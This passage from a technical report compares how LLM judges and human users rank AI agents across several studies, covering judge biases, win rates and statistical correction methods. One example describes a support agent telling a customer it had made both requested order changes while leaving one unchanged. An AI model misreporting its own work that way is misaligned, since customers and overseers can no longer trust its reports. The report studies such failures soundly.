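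Random errors could produce much of the mismatch. A judge that matched each vote with a probability of two thirds, whichever agents it was comparing, would eventually rank them correctly given enough comparisons, as the theory section explained. With 500 comparisons distributed like the full data, its expected ρ would be roughly 0.75. All three real judges were below that, Luna by a wide margin, so they probably also favoured some agents more than users did. With only 12 agents, though, chance could still explain the gap.

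### What users and judges favoured

DSArena provides better evidence that users and judges looked for different things. For each of several features, it measured how often users chose the analysis with more of that feature, and how often judges did.

| Analysis with | Users chose it | Judges chose it, on average |
|---|---|---|
| More figures | 69.7% | 56.7% |
| More pages | 68.9% | 57.6% |
| Shorter running time | 37.4% | 31.1% |
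| More tool calls | 60.6% | 67.9% |
| More generated files | 64.9% | 71.7% |

Users and judges hardly differed on word count or the number of tables, so users weren't simply drawn to longer reports. The judges' written explanations stressed validation, consistent numbers and statistical support for the conclusions. The difference on running time may have arisen because users had waited for the analyses, which took 12 minutes on average, while the judges only read the results.

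But the 500 comparisons may not be typical. Across all 2,038, users chose the report with more figures only 57.2% of the time and the one with more pages 50.4% of the time. A random sample of 500 would almost never differ from the full data by 12 or 18 points. The gap between users and judges is real on these 500 comparisons but could be much smaller across the whole site, since the users' rate for figures in the full data is nearly the same as the judges' rate in the sample.

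In 37 of the 500 comparisons, the judges agreed that one report had the better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 40.5% of these cases, compared with 67.6% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 78.4% for each of the other two judges. One case was a survival analysis, which estimates how long it takes for something to happen. All three judges picked GPT-5.6 Terra's report, and two praised it for handling subjects whose outcome was still unknown and for not treating "no significant difference" as proof that two groups were the same. The user preferred the competing report, which had stronger charts.

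These cases are limited evidence. The judges themselves assessed which reports were "more correct", so it isn't surprising that they mostly chose those reports. The users' 40.5% is 15 of 37, which is compatible with an even split. Each judge disagreed with users on about 165 to 170 comparisons, so these cases can account for at most about a fifth of the disagreements.

Figures seem to matter to users. DSArena's researchers fitted a statistical model to all 2,038 votes. The model controlled for which agents were competing and for eight other features, such as length and running time, and responses with more figures still tended to win more often. A support team could see something similar if one of its agents puts order details in a table and another gives them in a sentence. Customers might prefer the table, while a judge might give more weight to the number of checks in the log.

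### Phone agents and completed tasks

The human labels in MobileJudgeBench, Wang and colleagues' benchmark for phone agents, depend less on personal taste. Four models attempted tasks from six existing benchmarks on simulated Android phones, producing 931 runs. Two to four graduate students watched each run and labelled it a success or a failure. They could see every screenshot, every action and the agent's reasoning. Pairs of annotators agreed 88.4% of the time, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion.

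The researchers then tested 30 judges by combining six methods with five language models. The judges' accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. The methods differed mainly in the evidence they used, from the last screenshot to the whole run. One relied mostly on text descriptions of the screen. A simple method that showed the judge up to 48 small screenshots did at least as well as the more elaborate ones. Showing only the last screenshot lowered this method's accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 points, depending on the model.

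In one task, for example, the agent had to create a folder called "Agent_created". It did so, then moved to another part of the file system, and most of the judges marked the run as a failure because the last screenshot showed a different location. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, 48 runs were misjudged by at least four of five methods, and 12 of those runs involved this kind of mistake. Such mistakes can also distort a ranking, because an agent that tidies up or returns to the home screen after finishing would lose points that an agent that simply stops would keep.

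Judges also made opposite kinds of errors depending on the model they used. Of the 48 runs that most methods got wrong with GPT-5-mini, 30 were successes that the judges rejected. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of the 78 such runs were failures that the judges accepted. For example, judges accepted a run that had opened any parking lot when the task was to find the nearest one.

### Which kind of accuracy predicts a good ranking

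Wang and colleagues ranked agents by success rate, once from the human labels and once from each judge's verdicts. Spearman's ρ between the human ranking and each judge's ranking ranged from 0.69 to 0.97. They then checked which measures of accuracy on single runs were associated with a high ρ across the 30 judges.

| Measure of accuracy | Meaning | Correlation with ranking quality |
|---|---|---|
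| F1 | The harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.90 |
| Accuracy | The share of all runs the judge labels correctly | 0.89 |
| Balanced accuracy | The average of its accuracy on successes and on failures | 0.87 |
| Recall | The share of real successes it accepts | 0.74 |
| Precision | The share of accepted runs that are real successes | 0.00 |

A small calculation helps explain this pattern. Let r be the judge's recall and f the share of failures it wrongly accepts. Then, for an agent with a true success rate s,

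judge's success rate = f + (r − f)s

If r and f are the same for every agent, and r is larger than f, the judge ranks the agents correctly but shrinks the differences between them to r − f times their original size. This factor equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, so it plays the same role as 2q − 1 in the theory section. The differences are larger, and so easier to detect, when balanced accuracy is higher.

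Precision is a poor guide to r − f, because a judge can get high precision by accepting only the most obvious successes. The judge that combined Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the text-based method had a precision of 91%, among the highest, but it accepted only 67% of the real successes and had the lowest ρ, 0.69.

Balanced accuracy isn't enough to predict whether the ranking will be right either, because r and f can differ between agents. That judge had a balanced accuracy of 80%. Another, which combined Qwen2.5-VL-72B with a method that used every screenshot, had 79% but a ρ of 0.92. It was very lenient and misestimated the agents' success rates by 17 points on average, but it must have been about equally lenient to most of them, because their order barely changed.

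These correlations don't quite measure what a product team needs, because the 24 "agents" in the ranking are four models on six benchmarks. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, for example, succeeded on 14% of its runs on one benchmark and 54% on another. Ranking the second result above the first raises a judge's correlation, but it only shows that the judge can tell hard tasks from easy ones. Of the 276 pairs of "agents", just 36 compare two models on the same benchmark.

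Adding up each model's runs gives success rates of 78% for GPT-5-mini, 53% for UI-TARS-72B, 39% for Llama-3.3-70B and 36% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. So there are only four real versions, and one is far ahead of the rest. As the permutation tests showed, even a perfect ranking of four versions isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The study's findings about judges' accuracy on single runs are better supported than its ρ of 0.97.

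The researchers chose the most accurate of the 30 judges on five benchmarks and tested it on the sixth, holding out each benchmark in turn. The chosen judge always ranked in the top nine on the held-out benchmark, and on average it was 2.2 points less accurate than the best judge there. Other teams could therefore reasonably start a new task with a judge that did well on earlier ones.

### Customer-service agents and checked success

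Bodhwani and colleagues, at Amazon, tested a procedure close to the support team's. A language model played the customer, an agent handled the request, and a judge scored the conversation from 1 to 7. The tasks came from a benchmark of retail and airline requests, such as changing an order or rebooking a flight. The researchers compared 25 agent configurations, made from 13 models from six developers. They ran most of the models at two temperature settings, which control how random a model's output is.

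The reference ranking ordered these 25 agents by the share of tasks each completed, according to the benchmark's checks of the database and of what the agent told the customer. No one voted between the agents, so the ranking does not measure human preference.

With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, ρ was 0.94 over all 25 agents. The other three judges scored between 0.84 and 0.94. The result also held when a different model played the customer. But the agents ranged from 28% of tasks completed to 87%, and most of that agreement came from pairs that were far apart:

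- In 211 pairs, the agents' success rates differed by at least 10 points, and Opus 4.8 preferred the weaker agent in 0.9% of them.
- In 87 pairs, they differed by less than 10 points, and it preferred the weaker agent in 31%.

The 31% has a wide interval (12% to 50%) because many of the pairs share a model. When Bodhwani and colleagues counted only pairs whose two scores were within 5 points of each other, the figure rose to 45%, which is close to what guessing would give. Among the 11 strongest agents, ρ was between 0.25 and 0.51, depending on the judge. The table shows the top nine.

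| Agent | Tasks completed | Rank by success | Rank by Opus 4.8 | Rank by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, temperature 0.7 | 87% | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84% | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, temperature 0.7 | 80% | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78% | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, temperature 0.7 | 75% | 8 | 9 | 5 |
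| GPT-5.4, temperature 0.7 | 74% | 9 | 3 | 3 |

Both judges ranked the three OpenAI agents highest. A preference for models from the judge's own family can't fully explain this, since one of the judges, Opus 4.8, is an Anthropic model. A team that shipped the judges' first choice, GPT-5.5, would have done well, because its success rate is only three percentage points below the best and the difference could be chance. A team that could not use GPT-5.5 and shipped the second choice would have had an agent that completed 77% of tasks, when another available agent completed 87%.

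Some of the reversals on close pairs may be errors in the reference. The strong agents' success rates have standard errors of about three points. If two agents really differ by five points and their results are independent, the reference will put them in the wrong order about one time in eight. Bodhwani and colleagues argue against this explanation on the grounds that different scoring methods mostly reversed different pairs. Of the 60 close pairs reversed by at least one of five methods, only four were reversed by all five. But noise in the methods could produce the same pattern when agents are this close.

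Averaging the scores of all four judges didn't help, and the combined judge still got 27 of the 87 close pairs wrong. Leaving a pair undecided when the gap between the agents' scores was within its sampling noise did help. Between a third and a half of the close pairs still got a decision, and about 15% of those decisions were wrong. The test plan recommends the same "undecided" result for close win rates.

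Such results depend on which agents are compared. In a separate test, Bodhwani and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 12 configurations, four of them deliberately impaired, for example by a tight limit on steps or reply length. Simply checking whether each conversation ended normally gave a ρ of 0.87 with task success, compared with 0.80 for the judge. On the 25 agents, whose failures nearly all happened in conversations that ended normally, the same check gave 0.51 and the judge 0.94.

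### When customers are satisfied but the task has failed

Bodhwani and colleagues also had three raters read 150 conversations and score how satisfied they would have been as the customer in each. The raters gave 40 conversations an average of at least 5 out of 7. The agent had failed the task in 23 of these (57.5%), nearly the same as its failure rate across all 150 (57.3%), so high satisfaction did not help predict whether the agent had succeeded. Across all 150, the correlation between satisfaction and success was −0.15, with an interval from about −0.30 to 0.01, which is consistent with at most a very weak positive link.

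In one conversation, a customer asked the agent to change all his pending T-shirt orders to a purple V-neck in a small. The agent confirmed his identity, listed the options and reported that it had made both changes, but it left one pending order unchanged. The raters gave it 5.5, and the judge gave it 7. Even a judge that reads the tool calls can miss this kind of failure, because the log doesn't list what the agent left out.

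The raters could hardly have noticed the failures, because they saw only the visible conversation and their instructions told them to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics". A real customer would find out later, when the wrong T-shirt arrived. The finding therefore applies best to ratings that people give right after a chat, such as in a support survey. Customers' opinions a week later might track success much more closely.

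The judges' results varied with what they read and how they were told to score. One judge read the full transcript, the tool calls and the task, and was told to score the agent as a supervisor would. Another read only the visible conversation and was told to score as a shopper would. The agent had failed in 40% of all conversations, compared with 20% of those that satisfied the supervisor judge and 33% of those that satisfied the shopper judge. Bodhwani and colleagues attribute the difference between the judges to the evidence they read, but their instructions also differed, so the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

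The researchers published the raters' average satisfaction with each of the 12 configurations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also allows a small test of rankings. The right-hand column below comes from those averages.

| Judge | ρ with checked success | ρ with human satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor, reads the tool calls and the task | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Shopper, reads only the conversation | 0.35 | 0.57 |

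People rated only about a dozen conversations per configuration, so the difference between 0.41 and 0.57 could easily be chance. But it is in the expected direction, and one configuration shows why. A six-step limit cut the agent off before it could complete anything, so its success rate was zero. People still ranked it second of the 12 configurations, apparently because it was helpful up to that point. The shopper judge ranked it joint first and the supervisor judge ranked it ninth.

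No single ranking can match both references when they differ this much. The support team has to choose between a judge that predicts what customers will say after the chat and one that predicts whether they will get their refund. If it wants both, it needs two judges with separate rankings.

### Why the three studies got different results

| | *DSArena* | Wang and colleagues | Bodhwani and colleagues |
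|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Users' votes | People's labels of success or failure | Checks of the final result |
| Evidence behind the reference | Two complete analyses of the user's own data | Video, screenshots, actions and reasoning | The database and what the agent told the customer |
| Evidence the judge saw | The same two analyses | From one screenshot to the whole run | Conversation, tool calls and task |
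| Versions ranked | 12 agents | 4 models on 6 benchmarks | 25 configurations of 13 models |
| Spread of ability | Win rates from 15% to 89% | Success rates from 14% to 89% | Success rates from 28% to 87% |
| ρ | 0.46 to 0.64 | 0.69 to 0.97 | 0.84 to 0.94 |

All three studies include very weak and very strong agents, so the spread of ability doesn't explain why DSArena's correlations are so much lower. The small number of comparisons explains part of the gap. The rest probably comes from what each study compares the judge against. A judge and a person can both check whether an agent created a folder, but which of two sound analyses is more useful depends on who asked for it.

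People also disagree with each other about long runs, but nobody has measured by how much on DSArena, where each user votes on their own task. *C-World* (Xi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea from a different setting, in which people and judges ranked different models' runs on the same 40 requests, each of which took dozens of tool calls. One person's rankings correlated with another's at an average ρ of 0.77. Three judges' rankings correlated with people's at between 0.69 and 0.76, so the best judge agreed with a person about as well as a second person did. These rankings compare single runs on the same request, so they don't show how well the judges would rank the models overall.

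Many agent benchmarks report only that two automated judges agree with each other, without comparing them to humans. In *ARE-bench* (2026), which tests research agents, swapping the judge changed the ranking very little (ρ between 0.93 and 0.96). The paper leaves human annotation to future work. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) reports correlations of 0.95 to 0.99 between two judges' average scores for each agent configuration. As with the chat judges, such agreement can't replace human votes, because judges can share a bias. DSArena's three judges, for example, all seem to have preferred reports with more tool calls and files.

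None of these studies directly tests whether a judge can tell which of two similar agents customers will prefer, which is what the support team wants to know. DSArena compares agents that are similar enough, but it has too few votes on each pair. Bodhwani and colleagues have enough conversations, but their reference ranking is based on task success rather than customer preference.

The team can get closer to an answer with its own data. It should run all three agents on the same requests so that differences in difficulty don't affect the ranking. The judge should be given the tool calls and the order's final state along with the customer's request. Customers should vote on both the conversation and its result, for example after the refund was due. The team should also record what information the judge and the customers each had, so it can tell whether they disagree because of that information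 or because they prefer different things.

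## What a mismatch reveals about the judge

When a judge and the customers disagree about versions, the pattern in their win rates helps identify the cause. The table shows made-up win rates for three versions, based on the preferences of customers and of three judges that saw the same items.

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Order | τ | Mean error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 60% | 60% | 70% | A B C | | |
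| Judge 1 | 75% | 75% | 90% | A B C | 1 | 16.7 |
| Judge 2 | 60% | 45% | 55% | A C B | 0.33 | 10.0 |
| Judge 3 | 52% | 52% | 55% | A B C | 1 | 10.3 |

Judge 2 has the smallest mean error but is the only judge that ranks the versions in the wrong order. Lean towards one version doesn't separate the judges well either. Judge 2 leans towards C by 15 points and Judge 3 by 11.5, but Judge 3 does so only because it pulls every win rate towards 50%, which helps whichever version is weakest.

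The following procedure does separate them:

1. Confirm that both sets of win rates cover the same items and use the same rule for ties, and calculate an interval for each gap.
2. Convert the win rates into differences in Bradley–Terry strength, and see whether the judge multiplies these differences or shifts one version.
3. Run the check that fits the pattern.
4. Have other people look again at items on which the judge and the customers disagreed, because the votes may be at fault.

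In the first step, the team can often detect a lean before it can detect a reversal. If Judge 2 and the customers disagree on 35% of 200 items, the 15-point gap between them on B over C has an interval of about 7 to 23 points, so the team knows that the judge treats that pair differently from the customers. But the judge's own 45% has an interval from 38% to 52%, which includes 50%, so the team would have to call the judge's order of B and C undecided.

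For the second step, a win rate w corresponds to a strength difference of ln(w / (1 − w)).

| | A minus B | B minus C | A minus C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Judge 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 2.20 |
| Judge 2 | 0.41 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| Judge 3 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

Judge 1 multiplies the differences between versions in the customers' scores by about 2.6, and Judge 3 multiplies them by about 0.2. Multiplying by a positive number never changes the order. Judge 2 keeps the difference between A and B the same but raises C by about 0.6 relative to both, which can change the order.

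This step needs at least three versions. With only two, a judge that gives the winner 75% where humans give it 60% could be exaggerating the difference or favouring the winner. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) has this problem because it compared only two versions: raw output from a decompiler, which turns compiled software back into readable code, and the same output tidied up by a language model. A judge and one human rater both preferred the tidied code in at least 18 of 20 pairs, but the judge's gap in scores was 2.8 times as large as the human's, almost entirely because they scored the raw output differently. At least one of them is wrong about the raw output, and we can't tell which from the data.

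### Checks for each pattern

Judge 1's stretched margins suggest that it applies one standard where customers have different tastes. If nine people each chose the stronger version with the same probability as the customers, their majority vote would give it win rates of 73%, 73% and 90%. The team can test this explanation by having several customers vote on each request in a sample and taking the majority. If the majority's win rates move towards the judge's, differences between customers explain the stretched margins. If they stay near 60%, the customers agree with each other, and the judge is wrongly favouring the stronger version on some requests where it did worse.

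Judge 3 may make many random errors. A judge that matches customers on 60% of items, and whose errors don't depend on the version, would give win rates of 52%, 52% and 54%. But in *OSCAR*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that position bias produces the same kind of shrinkage, even if the team runs both orders and averages the results. When versions are close, position bias multiplies their strength differences by about 1 − D², where D is the rate at which the judge picks the first of two equally good answers minus the rate at which it picks the second. A judge that is exactly as sensitive to quality as the customers, but picks the first of two equally good answers 94% of the time, would have averaged win rates of 52%, 52% and 55%.

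Swapping the order of the answers distinguishes the position-following judge from the random one. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Judges Matters* that random errors alone can't make a judge's verdicts in the two orders conflict on more than half of the items. If a judge picks the answer it usually prefers with probability p each time, its verdicts conflict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. The position-following judge in the example would give conflicting verdicts on 88% of the A–B items, and the random one on about 48%. In their tests, Gemma 2 gave conflicting verdicts on 79% of pairs.

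The position-following judge is also more useful than the random judge, because its conflicting verdicts become ties, which add little noise. If the versions differ by about the same amount on every item, it needs roughly 430 items judged in both orders for an 80% chance of detecting A's lead over B, while the random judge needs about 2,500.

Judge 2's pattern suggests that it rewards something in C's answers that customers don't care about. The team should list what C's answers have that A's and B's lack, such as extra length, headings or a certain tone, then remove one feature at a time from copies of C's answers. If removing only the headings lowers C's win rate against B from 55% back towards 40%, the headings are the cause. Editing can't test whether the judge favours C because both come from the same developer, so testing that requires another judge from a different developer.

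### Own-family preference

When a judge prefers answers from its own model family, it may be biased towards them, or the answers may be good. Awuni and colleagues show how easily a study can confuse these two explanations. They had judges from four model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compare answers from the same four families on 194 prompts. Every judge saw every pair in both orders, and none saw its own answers.

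A fair measure of a judge's bias towards its own model family compares the win rate it gives that family's answers with the win rate other judges give the same answers. By this measure, the Qwen and Yi judges each favoured their own family by 7.6 points, Gemma by 8.4 and Llama by 3.4. Comparing a judge's win rates for its own family and for the others confuses bias with answer quality. On that comparison, the Qwen judge appeared to have a bias of 16 points, because it gave Qwen's answers a 62% win rate and the other families 46% on average, while the Yi judge appeared to have almost none. But judges from other families gave Qwen's answers a 54% win rate and Yi's 42%, so Qwen's answers were better and Yi's were worse.

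These lifts average 6.7 points, but part of that comes from the other judges favouring their own families over the one being measured. If all four judges favour their families equally, the lift over a neutral judge is three quarters as large, or about 5 points. That could reverse a preference of 53% to 47%, but it would explain only a third of the advantage Judge 2 gave C.

Two human annotators also labelled some of the pairs, and controlling for the labels they agreed on didn't reduce the family effect. Familiarity may partly explain the effect. Each judge could predict text from its own family much better, giving each token about twice the probability on average. Controlling for this predictability cut the effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues don't claim that predictability causes the effect, since more predictable text could also be better. All four families are from 2024, and the study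 included no commercial models.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) made a similar comparison, in which eight judges each ranked eight answers to medical questions. Judges ranked the two answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. One of those two answers was the judge's own, so the result doesn't show whether judges favour other models in their family or only themselves.

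Some apparent self-preference comes from a judge's trouble with hard questions. Earlier studies counted how often a judge voted for its own answer when that answer was wrong or worse. But a model that got a question wrong may be unable to recognise any wrong answer to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, reran the experiments of four such studies and added a control, in which the judge saw another model's equally wrong or inferior answer instead of its own. On a set of maths problems, Llama 3.2 3B voted for its own wrong answers 31% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 36% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B did prefer its own answers on the general-knowledge test MMLU, voting for its own wrong answers 65% of the time and for others' 42%.

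With this control, only 51% of the earlier results remained statistically significant, and the measured self-preference fell by about 90% on average. Larger judges were more likely to still show some self-preference. For open-ended tasks, Roytburg and colleagues used other language models to label which answer was worse, so those results depend on the labels being correct.

Awuni and colleagues change the judge and keep the answers the same, while Roytburg and colleagues do the reverse. JuStRank and Arena's self-preference analysis, both covered earlier, instead compared judges with human votes. Changing the judge is the easiest option for the support team. If judges from other families also score C about 15 points above the customers' figure, family preference isn't the main cause of the gap.

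The outside judge has to come from a family that none of the versions belongs to. Liu and colleagues prove that if all versions and judges come from just two families, the verdicts aren't enough to distinguish family preference from quality. For example, suppose a judge from each family compares two versions, one from each family, and both judges prefer each version 50% of the time. The versions may be equally good and the judges unbiased. Or the first version may be better, but its own family's judge underrates it and the other family's judge overrates the second version.

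### Length and elaboration

AlpacaEval's length correction is the best-known attempt to remove a judge's bias statistically. Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from which model wrote the answer, how much longer it is than the baseline's answer, and how hard the instruction is. They then set the length difference to zero and averaged the predictions, which estimates the win rate a model would have if its answers were as long as the baseline's. This correction raised AlpacaEval's ρ with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

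As the theory section described, Xu and colleagues proved that bias can't be separated from quality using verdicts alone if each thing being ranked has a fixed style. AlpacaEval partly avoids this problem because the same model's answers are longer than the baseline's on some instructions and shorter on others. But a model may write longer answers where the extra length is useful, so the regression can still count quality as bias.

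Xu and colleagues found that such corrections help on some datasets and hurt on others. LLMBar is a set of answer pairs with human labels, and parts of it are designed so that the worse answer looks better. On one of those parts, GPT-4o mini picked the longer answer 40% of the time, although the longer answer was better only 13% of the time. A correction for length and formatting raised its agreement with the labels from 58% to 86%. In a collection of news summaries, however, people gave longer summaries higher scores. With a correction for length, the method found 43% of the best summaries, down from 52%.

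The LLMBar correction worked because the researchers fitted it to the human labels. A team with only a few labels can still use them to decide whether to apply a correction, as the theory section suggested. In 6,000 simulated decisions with ten or more labels, no harmful correction passed this check. But with 40 labels, a helpful correction passed only 59% of the time.

Word count may also be the wrong thing to correct for. Judges penalised answers padded with obvious filler, but when two answers had the same content and only one added authoritative-sounding elaboration, GPT-4o mini always preferred that one. A team that compares only lengths could miss this bias.

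### Surface habits that go with quality

A judge can react to surface features and still rank versions well, as long as those features correlate with quality. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) took five benchmarks with known answers, removed any multiple-choice options, and had a judge compare two answers at a time and pick the one it was more confident was correct. They compared the resulting ranking of 10 to 27 models with the models' accuracy. With a small judge, gpt-oss-20b, ρ was above 0.9 on four of the five benchmarks.

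In about 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness couldn't decide the verdict. A ranking based only on those comparisons still put 84% of model pairs in the same order as accuracy did (τ = 0.68), compared with 90% for a ranking based on all comparisons (τ = 0.80).

Much of this came from repetition. Some models keep writing after their final answer, repeating sentences or the whole question. Judges tend to pick against answers with repetition, which are also more often wrong. To test whether repetition caused the verdicts, Remeli and Hardt added it to one answer in each of 500 pairs and had o3 judge them. When both answers were right or both wrong, adding repetition to the first answer cut the chance that o3 picked that answer from 65% to 29%, while adding it to the second raised the first answer's chance to 81%. When only one answer was right, repetition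 had little or no effect.

Correcting for length, formatting and judges' preference for their own model family barely changed these rankings. That doesn't contradict the LLMBar result, because no one designed these answers to mislead a judge. In addition, these rankings were compared with accuracy rather than human preference.

Rankings that rely on such a habit can become inaccurate when a version changes. If a developer adds a rule that cuts off repeated text, the model will rise in the judge's ranking without answering any more questions correctly. The same could happen if the support team's new instructions remove a habit that used to distinguish weak replies.

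The study is also relevant to the theory section's warning about judges that are weaker than the models they rank. On SimpleQA, which consists of hard factual questions, gpt-oss-20b answered only 5% correctly. As a judge, it put 38% of model pairs in the wrong order when it graded answers one at a time, but only 20% when it compared two answers.

### Errors that judges share

A panel of judges doesn't remove a bias that its members share. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much nine judges from seven families add to each other. The judges labelled sentence pairs, for example by whether the second sentence follows from the first, and Kohli counted a label as wrong if it differed from the majority label from 100 people.

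If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of k judges is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With φ = 0.39 and nine judges, that is 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring it above 1/φ, or 2.6. By the same formula, ten people were worth between 4 and 6 votes.

On the main dataset, the nine-judge panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. On the other two datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Using judges from different developers hardly helped, because their errors correlated almost as strongly as those of judges from the same developer. Methods that weight the judges by accuracy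 or estimate their error patterns closed at most 11% of the gap to the independent-judge accuracy.

Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, which makes the error rates higher than they would be on ordinary requests. The correlation was about the same on a set of answer pairs where the panel was right 93% of the time, so ambiguous items don't fully explain it.

Errors that judges share matter for a ranking if they favour the same version. The team can check for this by calculating the differences in strength between versions separately for each judge and comparing them with the customers'.

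### Ranking models that correct for the judge

Several recent methods build judges' faults into the Bradley–Terry model. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, give each judge k a sensitivity γₖ:

P(judge k picks i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γₖ(xᵢ − xⱼ)))

A judge with a γ near 0 is close to guessing and gets little weight. The method needs no human votes, because it estimates each judge's sensitivity from how strongly that judge's verdicts follow the ranking that best fits the whole panel.

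With ten judges and 20 models from the early Chatbot Arena, this raised ρ with the human ranking from 0.970 to 0.996. It also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, where humans had ranked it. But GPT-4's strength was 0.728 and Claude-v1's was 0.725, and both intervals ran from about 0.5 to 0.9, so the method hardly distinguished the top two.

Sensitivity only multiplies strength differences, so it can describe Judges 1 and 3 but not Judge 2. Xu, Tan and colleagues also assume that judges err independently, which Kohli's results contradict. If most of a panel favours C, the panel's ranking will too, and the most biased judges may get extra weight for agreeing with that ranking.

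Liu and colleagues add terms for position, length and own-family preference. In a reanalysis of MT-Bench with 20 judges, a model with sensitivities alone ranked Claude-v1 first among six chatbots. Adding the position term put GPT-4 first and matched the order from 1,689 human votes. This change only swapped the top two chatbots, so it is weak evidence that the method recovers human rankings.

There is stronger evidence that position bias hides how well judges can tell answers apart. In one dataset, Llama 4 Scout's estimated sensitivity rose from 0.36 to 0.67 after adjusting for position bias. On three of four datasets, the adjustment changed which three judges had the lowest sensitivity. A team that drops every judge that looks like Judge 3 may therefore drop the wrong judges.

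In *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) add a separate term for each judge's own preferences among versions, which can describe Judge 2. They tested it by adding a heavily biased source with about as many comparisons as all the other judges combined. The table shows ρ between each method's rankings before and after this addition.

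| Dataset | With preference terms | Sensitivity only |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| MT-Bench | 0.23 | −0.12 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.62 | −0.27 |
| In-house data | −0.33 | −0.33 |

The preference terms helped on the three public datasets, but a ρ of 0.17 or 0.23 is only a weak correlation with the original ranking. The method can show which versions judges disagree about, but not which judge agrees with customers.

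### Whether corrections work on new versions

The comparisons with human rankings above used the same models that the researchers had fitted the method to, so they don't show how well a correction would work on a new agent. That depends on what it corrects. Position bias is a property of the judge, so a correction for it should carry over to new versions, at least while the quality gaps between versions stay similar. A length correction carries over only if length is related to quality in the new version as it was in the old ones. Lowering C's score by 0.6 repairs Judge 2's ranking of A, B and C, but it doesn't help the team predict how the judge will score a version D unless they know which feature of C raised its score.

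A correction also has to be more precise when versions are closer in strength. *DIAL*, which calibrates judges with human votes, proves that the corrected ranking matches the human one if the largest error left in any version's strength is less than half the smallest strength difference between any two versions. If humans prefer one of the two closest versions 55% of the time, their strengths differ by 0.20, so every version's error must be below 0.10 to guarantee the order, which is a sixth of Judge 2's error on C.

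*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) calibrated a judge's scores with trusted labels on 5% of the sample. With 5,000 samples, the calibrated judge ranked 99% of the pairs among five versions correctly, at about a fourteenth of the cost of using trusted labels throughout. The paper also suggests reusing one calibration for many versions, which would save more but works only if a given judge score corresponds to the same human score for every version. If the judge gives replies from versions A and C 8 out of 10, but customers would give A's replies an 8 and C's a 6, no single conversion from judge scores to human scores can be right for both.

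Calibration can also lower agreement. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) found that calibration raised τ with human ratings from 0.67 to 0.69 on one task and lowered it from 0.49 to 0.46 on another. In one dataset, calibration turned many of a judge's 5s into 4s, and the judge's τ fell from 0.62 to 0.54.

The best evidence that a correction can carry over is Arena's test of AutoEval on models released later, but AutoEval learned from millions of votes. A team with a few past versions can run a small test of its own by leaving out each version in turn, fitting the correction to the others, and checking the corrected result for the left-out version against customer votes. If the corrected judge does no better than the uncorrected one across these tests, the team should collect new votes for each new agent instead of relying on the correction.

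### When the votes are at fault or the two value different things

The customers' votes, which have been the reference so far, can also be wrong. Awuni and colleagues hired three annotators and excluded one under rules they had set in advance. The excluded annotator gave almost every answer the same high confidence and wrote no notes, while the other two each wrote more than 200. This annotator's agreement with the other two was only slightly better than chance (κ of 0.14 to 0.18, compared with 0.48 between the other two).

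Careless votes pull human win rates towards 50%, which can make a good judge look like Judge 1. If a third of the votes are random, a true preference of 75% appears as 67%. For carelessness alone to make it appear as 60%, more than half of the votes would have to be random. The team can usually rule out carelessness as the full explanation by having some customers vote on the same request twice.

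A judge and customers can also disagree when both are careful, because they look for different qualities. Yu and colleagues describe three pieces of code. One is correct but terse, one is polished but has a subtle fatal bug, and one is incomplete. An expert ranks the correct one first, while two general evaluators rank the polished one first. Pooling all three votes puts the polished code first, and collecting more votes only makes that result look more certain.

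To find out which kind of mismatch it has, the team can send the disputed items to experts who don't know which version wrote which reply or how anyone voted. For Judge 2, customers might prefer B to C on 120 of 200 requests, while the judge prefers B on 90. They might disagree on 70 requests, with only customers choosing B on 50 and only the judge choosing B on 20. Both would then have chosen B on 70 of the other 130. If the experts agree with the shared choices on those 130, they will rank B first, as customers do, if they choose it on more than 30 of the 70 disputed requests. The team should also send the experts some undisputed requests, because customers and the judge can make the same mistake.

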